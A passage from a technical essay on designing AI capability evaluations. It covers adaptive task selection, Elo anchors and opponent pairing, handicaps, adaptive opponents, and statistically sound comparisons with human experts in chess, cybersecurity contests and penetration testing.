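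The correction depends on accurate calibration. If the bank overstates the difficulty of every hard task by 0.5 units, a strong system that sees only hard tasks gets an ability estimate 0.5 units too high, while a weak system's estimate is unaffected. More trials don't reduce this error. Calibration can also go out of date. When Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, the average error on a set of science questions was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

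New scaffolds cause a similar problem for agents. Ndzomga found that small sets of tasks still ranked agents well when the scaffold was new, but predicted their scores much less accurately. Small sets are therefore more reliable for judging which agent is stronger than for estimating how much stronger it is.

Giving every system the same small set of tasks doesn't guarantee fairness either. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their questions on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other developers. The fixed set ranked the three roughly in reverse order on TruthfulQA under two scoring methods, while the adaptive test got most of the order right. With only three models this is weak evidence, but it shows that a fixed set can favour systems that resemble those used to choose it.

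Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed set when comparability and simplicity matter most, and running the whole benchmark when it is short or the evaluation is a one-off. With a small agent suite, an evaluator could give every system the same eight tasks first, choose the remaining 16 adaptively, and check whether the results on the shared tasks agree with the ability estimates. The evaluator should also fix how many tasks come from each subject. Otherwise one system's result may depend mostly on cryptography and another's on web security, and the difference between them may not reflect general ability.

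Predictable selection also gives developers a reason to train on the tasks that come up most often. ATLAS reduces this risk by choosing at random among the five best questions at every step after the first. Two of its tests shared 11% to 23% of their questions on average, depending on the benchmark. A test that uses 24 tasks from a bank of 40 can't keep the overlap that low, because even two random selections of that size would share about 60% of their tasks. The evaluator has to keep such a bank private and keep adding new tasks.

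## Choosing opponents for head-to-head matches

An equal opponent gives the most information, but to find one the evaluator has to know how strong the available opponents are.

### Anchors and their errors

An anchor opponent is a player whose rating the evaluator already knows. A new player's most likely rating, R, is the one at which its expected total score against the anchors equals its actual total:

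Σ Sᵢ = Σ Eᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the result of game i and Eᵢ is the expected score from the Elo formula. Adding up the information from all the games gives the standard error, SE, but this treats the anchors' ratings as exact. If there is only one anchor and its rating has a standard error of s, the total error is √(SE² + s²). After 30 games against an equal anchor, SE is 63 points, and the total is 81 if s is 50. With 300 games the total is still 54, and no number of games can bring it below 50. Splitting the 30 games between two such anchors lowers the total from 81 to 73 if their errors are independent.

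The ratings of the opponents used as anchors are often uncertain. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had coding agents write 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages. They rated these programs against five anchors: two existing programs with published ratings and three levels of Stockfish. They had rated the Stockfish levels against the two existing programs, so an error in a published rating would affect all three levels. The Stockfish ratings also had margins of error of 112 to 126 points. The final calculation treated all the anchors' ratings as exact, so the reported intervals, some as narrow as ±55 points, don't include the uncertainty in those ratings.

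About a dozen programs lost or won every game against the anchors, so those games set only an upper or lower limit on their ratings. Acher and Jézéquel solved this by having the programs play each other and fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the games. A program too weak to score against any anchor could then get a rating from its games against programs that had scored against them.

### When the label is wrong

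Stockfish has a setting that limits its play to a chosen Elo rating, which makes it a convenient anchor. Acher and Jézéquel checked the setting on their own computer. The level labelled 2400 played at about 2050 and the level labelled 2600 at about 2150, so a labelled gap of 200 points was really about 100. The real gap between the levels labelled 1800 and 2200 was about 300. A player equal to the 2400 level should score 24% against the 2600 level if the labels are right, but 36% if the gap is only 100.

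The coding agents had used these labels to rate their own programs, and most of their estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. In the worst case, an agent rated its program at 2481, but it scored 1403 in the external test. Very short thinking times and small numbers of games also contributed to the overestimates.

An engine set to a given level also plays more strongly on a faster computer, so evaluators should recalibrate it on the machine they will use. Recalibrating took Acher and Jézéquel about an hour and 200 games.

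One agent tested its program with 1,200 games, 300 against each of four Stockfish levels. The last column shows each score converted into a rating with the Elo formula.

| Stockfish level | Assumed rating | Program's score | Implied rating of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1650 | 80% | 1891 |
| 8 | 1900 | 45% | 1865 |
| 10 | 2000 | 19% | 1748 |
| 13 | 2400 | 7.5% | 1964 |

The games against level 5 were more useful than Acher and Jézéquel suggest. They consider the games against levels 5 and 13 largely wasted, because the agent could have seen early on that level 5 was too weak and level 13 too strong. But the score of 80% against level 5 still gives 64% as much information as an even match, while the 7.5% against level 13 gives 28%.

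The assumed ratings are a bigger problem. With 300 games per level, each implied rating should have a standard error of 20 to 38 points, yet the implied ratings differ by more than 200. The agent combined them into an estimate of 1853 with a margin of 25 points, and the external test later gave 1989. An evaluator who uses several anchors should compare the implied ratings before averaging them, because a disagreement this large means some of the anchors' ratings are wrong or the Elo curve doesn't fit.

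### LLM Chess

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) rated language models in two stages. In the first, each model played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, and lost the game if it repeatedly failed to give a valid answer.

This cheap screen removed most of the models. Thirty-five models scored zero, always because they failed to produce valid moves. Among those that scored above zero, models without special training in reasoning won fewer than 1% of their games on average. Testing models that couldn't finish a game against stronger opponents would have added no information. The screen was too easy for OpenAI's o3, which won every game at its medium reasoning setting, so the results set no upper limit on its strength.

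In the second stage, the best models played Dragon 1, a chess engine with 25 levels. The engine's makers estimate level 1 at a rating of about 250 on the website chess.com, with 125 points more for each further level. The models usually played about 30 games per level. At its low reasoning setting, o3 came out highest, at 758, compared with an average of 611 for the site's users. This includes 35 points added because the models always played black. (Alternating colours would have made this correction unnecessary.)

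The table shows how much each level contributed to o3's rating. The model played 32 games at level 5 and 33 at each other level.

| Level | Labelled rating | Actual score | Score expected from the final rating | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 82% | 94% | 7% |
| 2 | 375 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 3 | 500 | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| 4 | 625 | 68% | 64% | 28% |
| 5 | 750 | 72% | 46% | 29% |
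| 10 | 1375 | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Levels 4 and 5 supplied 57% of the information from a third of the games, while levels 1 and 10 supplied only 10% from another third. At an average of about $8 per game, the games at levels 1 and 10 cost roughly $540. Kolasani and colleagues tried level 10 because o3 had done so well at level 5, but the same number of games at level 7 would have given about six times as much information as those at level 10.

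The standard error of o3's rating is 33 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 693 to 823. But the scores don't fit the curve. Based on level 1 alone, o3's rating would be 546; based on level 5 alone, it would be 948. That difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

xAI's Grok 3 Mini shows the same pattern. Its score fell from 52% at level 1 to 25% at level 5, as expected if those levels were 200 points apart instead of 500. Dragon's lower levels may be closer together than their labels, like Stockfish's. Alternatively, the models may lose some games through blunders that any opponent could punish. Matches between the engine's own levels would help to settle this, since level 2 should score 67% against level 1 if the labels are right. Until then, the 758 is much less certain than its interval suggests.

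These scores describe models from early 2025, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 play chess. The design is still useful for testing stronger models, because the engine's levels go up to a labelled rating of 3250.

### Who has played whom

When many players have unknown strengths, an evaluator can draw a comparison graph, with a point for each player and a line between any two that have played each other. If two players are connected only by a single chain of other players, the variance of their estimated rating difference (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the variances for each link. If each link has a standard error of 50 points, the rating difference between the players at the ends of a nine-link chain has a standard error of 150 points.

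*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), compares different ways of pairing players. With d players and n games, the total squared error in the estimated strengths is at best proportional to d²/n. An evaluator can achieve this by having everyone play everyone, or by having one central player face all the others. If the pairings form a chain, a ring, or two groups joined by a single pairing, the worst-case error can be proportional to at least d³/n. With 50 players, that is 50 times as large, ignoring constants.

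These results assume a limited range of strengths. When the range is wide, many direct games are mismatches, and a chain of closer games can be better. Suppose an evaluator has 120 games to measure the gap between two players who are 800 points apart, and can place other players of unknown strength evenly between them.

| Players in between | Gap in each match | Games in each match | Standard error of the 800-point gap |
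|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 120 | 160 points |
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 110 points |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | 148 points |
| 7 | 100 | 15 | 264 points |

The best of these plans uses one player in between, with a gap of 400 in each match. Every match in the last row is close to even, but there are so many links that their errors add up to more than the direct match's. (The longer chains do also rate more players.)

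### Picking the next pair

Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. Its active sampling favours pairs for which another vote should reduce the uncertainty most. A general rule of this kind comes from the D-optimal designs described earlier. If V is the current variance of the rating difference between two players, and p is the chance that one beats the other, one more game between them is worth

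gain = ln(1 + (ln 10/400)² × p(1 − p) × V)

and the evaluator picks the pair with the largest gain. Suppose two players look equal and the standard error of their difference is 40 points. Another two are 200 points apart with a standard error of 100. A game between the second pair is worth more than four times as much, because their difference is so much less certain.

Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, use a simpler version without the factor p(1 − p). They select pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest gain. By this measure, the selected pairs achieve at least 63% of the improvement of the best possible set.

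If only one model's rating matters, the evaluator can choose its opponents for that purpose. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, pick the match that most reduces

1 / Σⱼ cⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the model's opponents, cⱼ is the number of matches against opponent j, and pⱼ is the chance of beating it. They simulated twelve extra matches for selected players in seven datasets. On average, this rule narrowed the players' intervals more than Arena-style sampling did, and random matches hardly narrowed them at all. But even the best results were reductions of less than 1%, since most of the datasets already held thousands of matches. The formula also treats the opponents' ratings as exact, so it would accept an opponent that had hardly played anyone else.

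A central model links a pool efficiently, but the rankings may depend on it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes. It had appeared in only 6% of the votes, but 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Leaderboards often retire old models, so an evaluator should keep several well-connected models in a pool as anchors.

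### Preferring close rivals

Inclusion Arena collects votes from people using two AI-powered apps. It places a new model in its ranking by binary search (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025, *Inclusion Arena*). The new model plays a set number of matches against the model in the middle of the ranking, moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result, then repeats the process within that half. With 49 models this takes about five rounds. If each round had ten matches, a model 100 points stronger than its opponent would still lose most of them about 11% of the time, so the first placement can be wrong.

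After that, the platform mostly pairs models within a set rating distance and gives priority to pairs with few matches. In simulations with 100 models spread over 1,000 rating points, this made the total variance lower than under random pairing, by 37% after 10,000 matches and 32% after a million. The platform would therefore need about a third fewer matches for the same precision.

The benefit shrinks if the allowed distance is too small, because the graph becomes a long chain or even splits. If it splits, evaluators can't compare the two parts, however many games each has played. In another of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the estimates were most accurate with a limit of around 150 points. The method also gives every model a minimum number of possible opponents, even if none is within the limit. An evaluator with a small pool should also reserve some games for pairs that are further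 apart, and check that every player has more than one route to the rest of the pool.

### Handicaps

A chess program may be hundreds of points stronger than any available opponent. A handicap can make the match more even: the stronger player starts without one of its pieces, gets less time, or loses access to some of its tools. If the handicap is worth H points and the stronger player scores S, its rating without the handicap is

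R = opponent's rating + H + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S))

This requires a value for H, and any error in it adds to the total in the same way as an error in the anchor's rating. Suppose the real gap is 800 points and H is estimated at 700, with a standard error of 100. With 30 games, the total standard error is about 120 with the handicap and 320 without it. With 300 games, it is 102 with the handicap and 101 without it. Handicaps are therefore most useful when few games can be played, or when the evaluator can measure H very precisely.

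An evaluator can measure a small handicap by playing two copies of the same program against each other, one with the handicap and one without. If the handicapped copy scores 24%, the handicap lowers its rating by 200 points. A 700-point handicap would make the match too one-sided to be informative, so the evaluator should measure it in smaller steps.

The conversion also requires the handicap to weaken the tested player as much as it weakened the players used to measure it. This is doubtful for an extra chess piece, since a beginner may not know how to win with one. Kolasani and colleagues provide some evidence on restricted tools. When they removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 63% to 37%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 95% to 87%. Both drops equal about 190 Elo points, although the first is larger in percentage points.

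Putting the board and legal moves in the prompt, instead of making the model request them, also helped the two models unequally. Grok 3 Mini gained about 80 points and o4-mini about 410. With only 30 games per condition, all these values could easily be off by 100 points or more.

Time limits are easier to adjust gradually until the score is close to even. But their effect depends on the player and the hardware, and it may be smaller when both sides already have plenty of time. When the two players are close in strength, the evaluator can avoid the conversion by giving each the handicap in half the games, as Stockfish's testers do with unbalanced openings.

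### Strengths that run in a circle

A single rating implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real players can break this rule because one player's style may exploit another's weakness. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. In 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20 agents, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If a coin toss decided each pairing, the figure would be 25%. Some of these circles may be due to chance, which can easily reverse the result between nearly equal agents.

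The choice of opponents can determine who comes first. In a tournament of 50 agents, the one that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won heavily against weak agents. One group of agents, which had trained against fixed outside opponents, did best against all four outside opponents in the test, two of which were language models. But in a playoff against the other trained agents, the group had an average rank of 17.7 out of 20. An evaluator who used only the outside opponents would have ranked this group first.

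Wang and colleagues describe a model that gives each player two numbers, u and v:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)))

If v is 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If three players' points (u, v) are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each player beats the next 70% of the time, but all three would have equal ratings under the Bradley–Terry model. The values of v fitted to Inclusion Arena's votes were close to 1, so a single rating probably works well there. The values for Chatbot Arena were more spread out.

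A round robin, in which every player meets every other, is the best protection against circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) because it shows them directly. An evaluator who can't afford one can use several anchors of similar strength but different styles, and report the score against each. Several levels of one engine are a poor substitute, since they probably share its style. Matching only close rivals can also miss circles, because many pairs never meet. Acher and Jézéquel ran a round robin among their chess programs, and its ratings correlated at 0.94 with those from the anchors, so circles were probably a minor problem there.

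If circles are common, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an average score has a clear meaning only for a stated mix of opponents. The evaluator should choose a mix that resembles the opponents the system will face in use.

### Opponents that learn

Some opponents improve during a match. Between sessions, Libratus, a poker program that beat professionals, computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents used most. Similarly, a defender in a security test may fix each weakness after an attack.

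If a strategy becomes less likely to win as more games are played, its past results overstate its chance of winning the next game. Suppose it wins 80% of the time at first, and its chance falls by one percentage point after every game. After 30 games its expected record is 65.5%, but its chance of winning the 31st is only 50%. Comparing the first 15 games with the last 15 is a useful check, but the difference has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the check would often miss a decline of this size.

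In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study how to decide whether a strategy will still meet a target in the next game. If the decision to stop practice depends only on results the opponent can also see, the opponent can predict when practice will end and adapt just before the game that counts. They prove that no stopping rule of this kind can both avoid false approvals and reliably approve strategies that deserve approval.

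Their solution is to keep the stopping time secret. Before the test, the evaluator draws a hidden threshold at random between 0 and 1. A score rises with the evidence that the strategy beats the target, and the evaluator approves the strategy when the score reaches the threshold. No single game can raise the score by more than ε, the accepted risk of a false approval, so the opponent can't predict well when the evaluator will approve the strategy.

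The secrecy increases the number of games needed, which grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the accepted risk. Against an opponent that never changes, the number would grow only with ln(1/ε). Ignoring constants, that is about seven times as many games at an accepted risk of 5%, and about 22 times as many at 1%. The method also assumes that once the strategy's chance of winning has fallen below the target, it doesn't recover while the player keeps using that strategy.

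If the opponent is a program, the evaluator can usually avoid all this by restoring it to the same saved state before every game. The tested system must also be reset if it can remember earlier games. In LLM Chess, the models received no record of earlier games or even earlier moves, so they couldn't learn about the engine. Resetting the opponent measures how the system performs against an opponent that has never played it before. If the system will face the same opponents repeatedly, the evaluator should let the opponents learn, run several separate matches with fresh opponents, and report how the score changes from the first game to the last.

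## Choosing human comparators

Most of the opponents in the last section were programs, which an evaluator can copy, reset and run overnight. People cost far more and can't be reset, but a claim that an AI system works at "expert level" requires experts to compare it with.

### Opponents, control groups and standards

People can take part in a test in three roles, and each role supports a different claim.

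| Role | What the people do | Claim the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Play, attack or defend against the system | The system beats people of this strength in a certain share of matches |
| Control group | Attempt a task without AI, while a similar group attempts it with AI | AI help raises people's success rate by a certain amount |
| Standard | Attempt the same tasks as the system, separately | The system does better or worse than a certain level of skill, such as the median professional |

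Human participants can play different roles in the same event. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend a computer network against veteran hackers. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the April 2026 final, in which a team of Anthropic's AI agents competed alongside ten student teams and came seventh. The hackers were the agents' opponents, and the student teams were the standard for judging the agents' performance. The result doesn't show whether the agents would have helped a student team. Testing that would require a control group, as in RAND's trial of chatbots.

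*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The people working alone should have search engines and ordinary software, or the AI will get credit for help that was already available. The AI-alone condition shows whether people added anything or only passed on the model's answer.

Their main measure is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. A small control group can produce this by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 people succeeds.

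### The right people or the best match

An evaluator learns the most about a system's ability by comparing it with people it beats about half the time, but those may not be the people the evaluation is about. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both consider it high-risk if a system can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Both companies also worry about systems that help malicious novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Testing for these risks requires junior researchers and novices, respectively, even if the system nearly always beats them or nearly always loses.

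Very few people can also be enough to show which side is better when the comparison is lopsided. If a system outscores all six novices in a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all novices it would outscore runs from 54% to 100%, so it probably outperforms most novices. No sample size would show which side is better if the system would outscore exactly half of all novices, because neither side is.

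When the evaluator doesn't know how the system compares with people, or has questions about several groups, it is better to test people at a range of skill levels. Giving novices, working professionals and top specialists the same tasks measures the gaps between the groups as well as where the system falls among them.

Suppose a system beats five of ten professionals, so its estimated ability equals theirs, with a standard error of 0.63 units. If specialists are two units stronger, with a standard error of 0.5, the system should beat a specialist about 12% of the time. But the combined error is 0.8 units, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 40%. An evaluator who needs a firm answer about specialists should spend the rest of the budget on testing against them. A ladder of increasingly skilled comparators is also useful when systems are improving quickly, because the next system may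 need a stronger opponent.

Anthropic (2025) built something like a ladder by entering its Claude models in seven cybersecurity contests during 2025. These are five of the results:

| Contest | Human competitors | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | Mainly high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Western regional cyber defence final | College teams | 6th of 9 |
| Airbnb's contest | Invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180 |
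| PlaidCTF | Experienced hackers | Solved nothing |
| DEF CON qualifier | Leading specialists | Solved nothing |

Claude did worse against stronger competitors, but the challenges changed too, so nobody can calculate the gaps between the levels of competition. The hardest contests also had a floor effect among the human teams. In PlaidCTF, Claude and about 70% of the teams solved nothing, so Claude tied with most of them.

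### Ten professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison with working professionals took place on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a Stanford-led team (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for weaknesses. AI agents searched the same network using the same type of virtual machine.

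Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The best AI configuration combined several models in ARTEMIS, a scaffold the team built for this work. It scored 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine, who scored between 25.4 and 90.0. The winner also had a head start from studying the network from outside before receiving the test machine.

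The scoring had no penalty for false or duplicate reports. The graders rejected two of this configuration's 11 submissions, compared with two of the professionals' 71. An employer who has to check every report might rank the agent lower.

The AI run outscored nine of the ten professionals. If they were a random sample of their profession, the 95% interval for the share of the profession this run would outscore is about 55% to 99.7%. If the true share were at the lower limit, a run would outscore nine or more of ten people only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result barely supports the claim that the run beat the median professional, because the interval starts only slightly above 50%. If the run had outscored eight of ten, the interval would have started at 44%, too low to support that claim.

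The researchers recruited through word of mouth and professional communities, then chose participants based on a questionnaire about their experience. Several had found serious flaws in software with more than 500,000 users. The participants were probably better than the median professional, so the run would probably outscore a larger share of the profession than the ten results suggest.

The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of people. Lin and colleagues ran each AI configuration once, so all ten comparisons depend on the same run. The AI's most valuable finding in that run, write access to a shared folder, was worth 16 points. Without it, the AI would have scored 79.2 and beaten seven professionals instead of nine.

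One run is not enough to measure how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the configuration's average score could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 125, which would put it ahead of between six and all ten of the professionals. A second configuration, which used GPT-5 in the same scaffold, beat five of them, one by only 0.2 points.

### When the best expert sets the standard

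TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental judgement, used the best expert attempt at each of its eight tasks as the standard, rather than average expert performance. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

This protects the standard from an expert who had a bad week, but it also makes the standard depend on how many experts the evaluator hires. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of n attempts rises as follows:

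| Experts per task | Average percentile of the best | Standard deviations above the average expert | Chance that an equally able system beats the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 | 33% |
| 3 | 75th | 0.85 | 25% |
| 5 | 83rd | 1.16 | 17% |
| 10 | 91st | 1.54 | 9% |

The last column describes a single run by a system whose scores vary the same way the experts' do. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, so such a system would have fallen short of the standard about three times in four. Opus 5.5 beat the standard on average over its runs, so its lead over a typical expert is probably larger than the published multiplier of 2.30.

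The best of three is also a less stable standard than the average of three. The best score typically varies by 0.75 standard deviations from one panel of experts to another, and the average by 0.58. TasteVal's confidence intervals don't include this variation, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed. A different panel could have raised or lowered every model's multiplier together.

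An evaluator who uses the best expert attempt as the comparator should hire the same number of experts for every task and also report the average. Whether a high standard is cautious depends on the decision. A high standard makes it harder to claim that a system is better than experts, but it can also delay the warning that a system has passed an ordinary expert.

The same effect can also inflate the AI's score. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the challenges from a 24-hour campus contest. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place against the human teams, and cost $96. But the best of 12 equally good agents would score 1.6 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. An evaluator can avoid this by using old challenges to choose one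 agent and entering only that one.

### Who enters a competition

Open competitions provide hundreds of human comparators for almost nothing, but the organizers don't choose who enters. In NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's November 2025 event, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was only 1.69.

Much of the difference comes from people who barely took part, since over half of the human-only teams solved nothing. If the solve rates are averages over all the teams that attempted a challenge, leaving out those that solved nothing reduces the ratio from 3.2 to about 2. The best human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

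The AI teams were not a random sample of AI systems either, and they had human supervisors. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how an agent called BoxPwnr came fifth in the AI competition, which offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams. Its owner solved no challenges by hand, but watched the models and prompted them to try new approaches when they stopped.

In a later Hack The Box event, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, teams could choose whether to bring agents, and 17 of the top 25 did. A simple comparison of teams with and without agents would overstate AI's contribution by including skill that the strongest teams already had.

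Humans and AI agents may not compete on equal terms even when they attempt the same challenges. In the 2026 defence final, each student team had eight members, while Anthropic's team had up to 32 agents. Whether this was unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to find out what a fixed budget can buy, the two sides should cost the same, and 32 agents may well cost less than eight people. Comparing the skill of one agent with that of one person instead requires equal numbers of agents and people.

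The AI team and the students also faced different attackers. The Star reports that two of the seven veteran hackers, who relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code, concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students. The attack on the AI team, which finished seventh, may therefore have been heavier.

In the first of Anthropic's 2025 defence contests, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the regional final that followed, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. The terms were closer to equal at the 2026 regional final. According to *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same systems and received the same assignments as the students.

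Small accidents can also change a ranking. In Palisade's first contest, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, which lowered its rank by eight places.

### Giving people a fair test

Test conditions can determine whether people outscore most AI models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people answer questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they answered 67% correctly, and 13 of 20 AI models scored higher. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81% correctly, and only six models scored higher.

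On longer tasks too, the comparison with humans can depend on the time limit. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. The ten hours in the penetration-testing study may also have favoured the agents, because professionals usually take one to two weeks for such work. An evaluator should record each side's score throughout the test so that readers can see this effect.

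The same tools can suit one side better than the other. In the penetration-testing study, 80% of the professionals found a serious weakness that required using a Windows machine through its graphical interface. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the interface well and missed the weakness. But it broke into an old server that the professionals couldn't open in their browsers, by using a command-line tool that ignored the server's outdated encryption. An evaluator who wants to compare skill should let each side use its usual tools and list any that only one side had.

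People also need time to learn an unfamiliar set-up. In TasteVal, experts described experiments to an AI programmer, and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or broke the rules. It rejected about 12% of the experts' experiments, compared with 2% of Opus 5.5's. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections didn't use any of the computing budget, but a practice task would have saved the experts some time.

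Pay affects who signs up and how hard they work. A flat $2,000 for ten hours is enough to attract professionals, but someone who finds three weaknesses earns as much as someone who finds 13. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of $200 an hour plus bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores. The bonus should reward what the AI system is scored on, because a bonus for speed, for instance, can make people less careful.

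The evaluator also has to decide how much AI help to allow. TasteVal let everyone use the same AI programmer but isolated skill at designing experiments and interpreting results by barring experts from using AI for either. The students in Tang and colleagues' contest had AI assistants, so second place there is measured against people with AI help. To support a claim about unaided people, the evaluator needs to ban AI help and enforce the ban, such as with screen recordings. People should have the AI tools they normally use if the claim is about whether AI could replace today's workers.

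If possible, anyone whose judgement affects the result should not know which side is human. TasteVal didn't tell its AI programmer whether the experiments came from a human or a model. Blinding the graders of written reports is harder because the style can reveal who wrote them. For example, six of the best ARTEMIS configuration's 11 reports had titles beginning with "Critical", while none of the professionals' did. Someone not involved in grading could first rewrite all the reports in the same style.

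Readers can only judge these choices if the evaluator reports them. Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 reports on visual question benchmarks had no human results at all, and only one mentioned a time limit. STREAM sets minimum requirements for a human baseline and further ones for full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, including likely bias |
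| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, time actually spent and any problems |

When there is no human baseline, the evaluator should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with other AI models, because each new model can look unremarkable next to the last even as models become more dangerous.

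STREAM was written for chemical and biological tests, but its requirements suit other fields. Lin and colleagues' study would meet most of them, since it lists each participant's certifications and experience and describes the recruitment, pay and time limit. Its main omission is an interval around the human results.

### More people or more AI runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure the difference between an AI system's average score and the average professional's. With m people and n independent AI runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

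variance = σₕ²/m + σₐ²/n

where σₕ is the standard deviation of scores among people and σₐ is the standard deviation among AI runs.

In the penetration-testing study, the professionals' scores had a standard deviation of 28.4 points. The best AI run cost $944, so ten people and one run cost $20,944 before supervision and grading. The table shows other ways to spend about the same amount, assuming σₐ is 15 points.

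| People | AI runs | Variance from people | Variance from AI runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 81 | 225 | 17.5 points |
| 9 | 3 | 89 | 75 | 12.8 points |
| 8 | 5 | 101 | 45 | 12.1 points |
| 6 | 9 | 134 | 25 | 12.6 points |
| 4 | 13 | 201 | 17 | 14.8 points |

Hiring one fewer professional would pay for two more AI runs and reduce the standard error by more than a quarter. Even if σₐ were only 5 points, eight people and five runs would be about as precise as ten people and one run, and the evaluator would also learn how much the runs vary. But more AI runs can't make up for having too few people. With ten professionals, the standard error can't fall below 9 points, no matter how many AI runs are added.

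The most precise split for a given budget is

n/m = (σₐ/σₕ) × √(cost per person / cost per AI run)

which comes to about three AI runs for every four people in this example. The square root means that even a large difference in cost changes the split only moderately. In TasteVal, an expert's run cost 32 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. If both sides' scores vary equally, the best split for testing that one model is about six AI runs per expert, not 32.

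One group of people can serve as the standard for many models, which makes it worthwhile to hire more people. For 20 models that each cost as much to run as Opus 5.5, the best split would be only about 1.3 runs of each model per expert. The error from the choice of people would be the same for every model, so it would affect each model's measured distance from the human standard but not how the models rank against each other.

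## How many runs, how many tasks and how long a match

An evaluator who has chosen the difficulty and the comparators still has to divide the budget between new tasks and repeated runs of the same ones. An average pass rate can be wrong because the evaluator happened to pick unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the system was lucky or unlucky in its runs. Repeating runs reduces only the second kind of error.

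### Two sources of error

If a system attempts m tasks n times each, the variance of its average pass rate is

Var = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the system's true pass rate between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance of results between runs of the same task. The formula applies when the evaluator wants to know how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind. If only these m tasks matter, the first term disappears, and enough runs can make the error as small as the evaluator likes.

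Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with true pass rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as if they came from different tasks gave 2.5 points, which is too low. More runs per task would shrink this incorrect figure further, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

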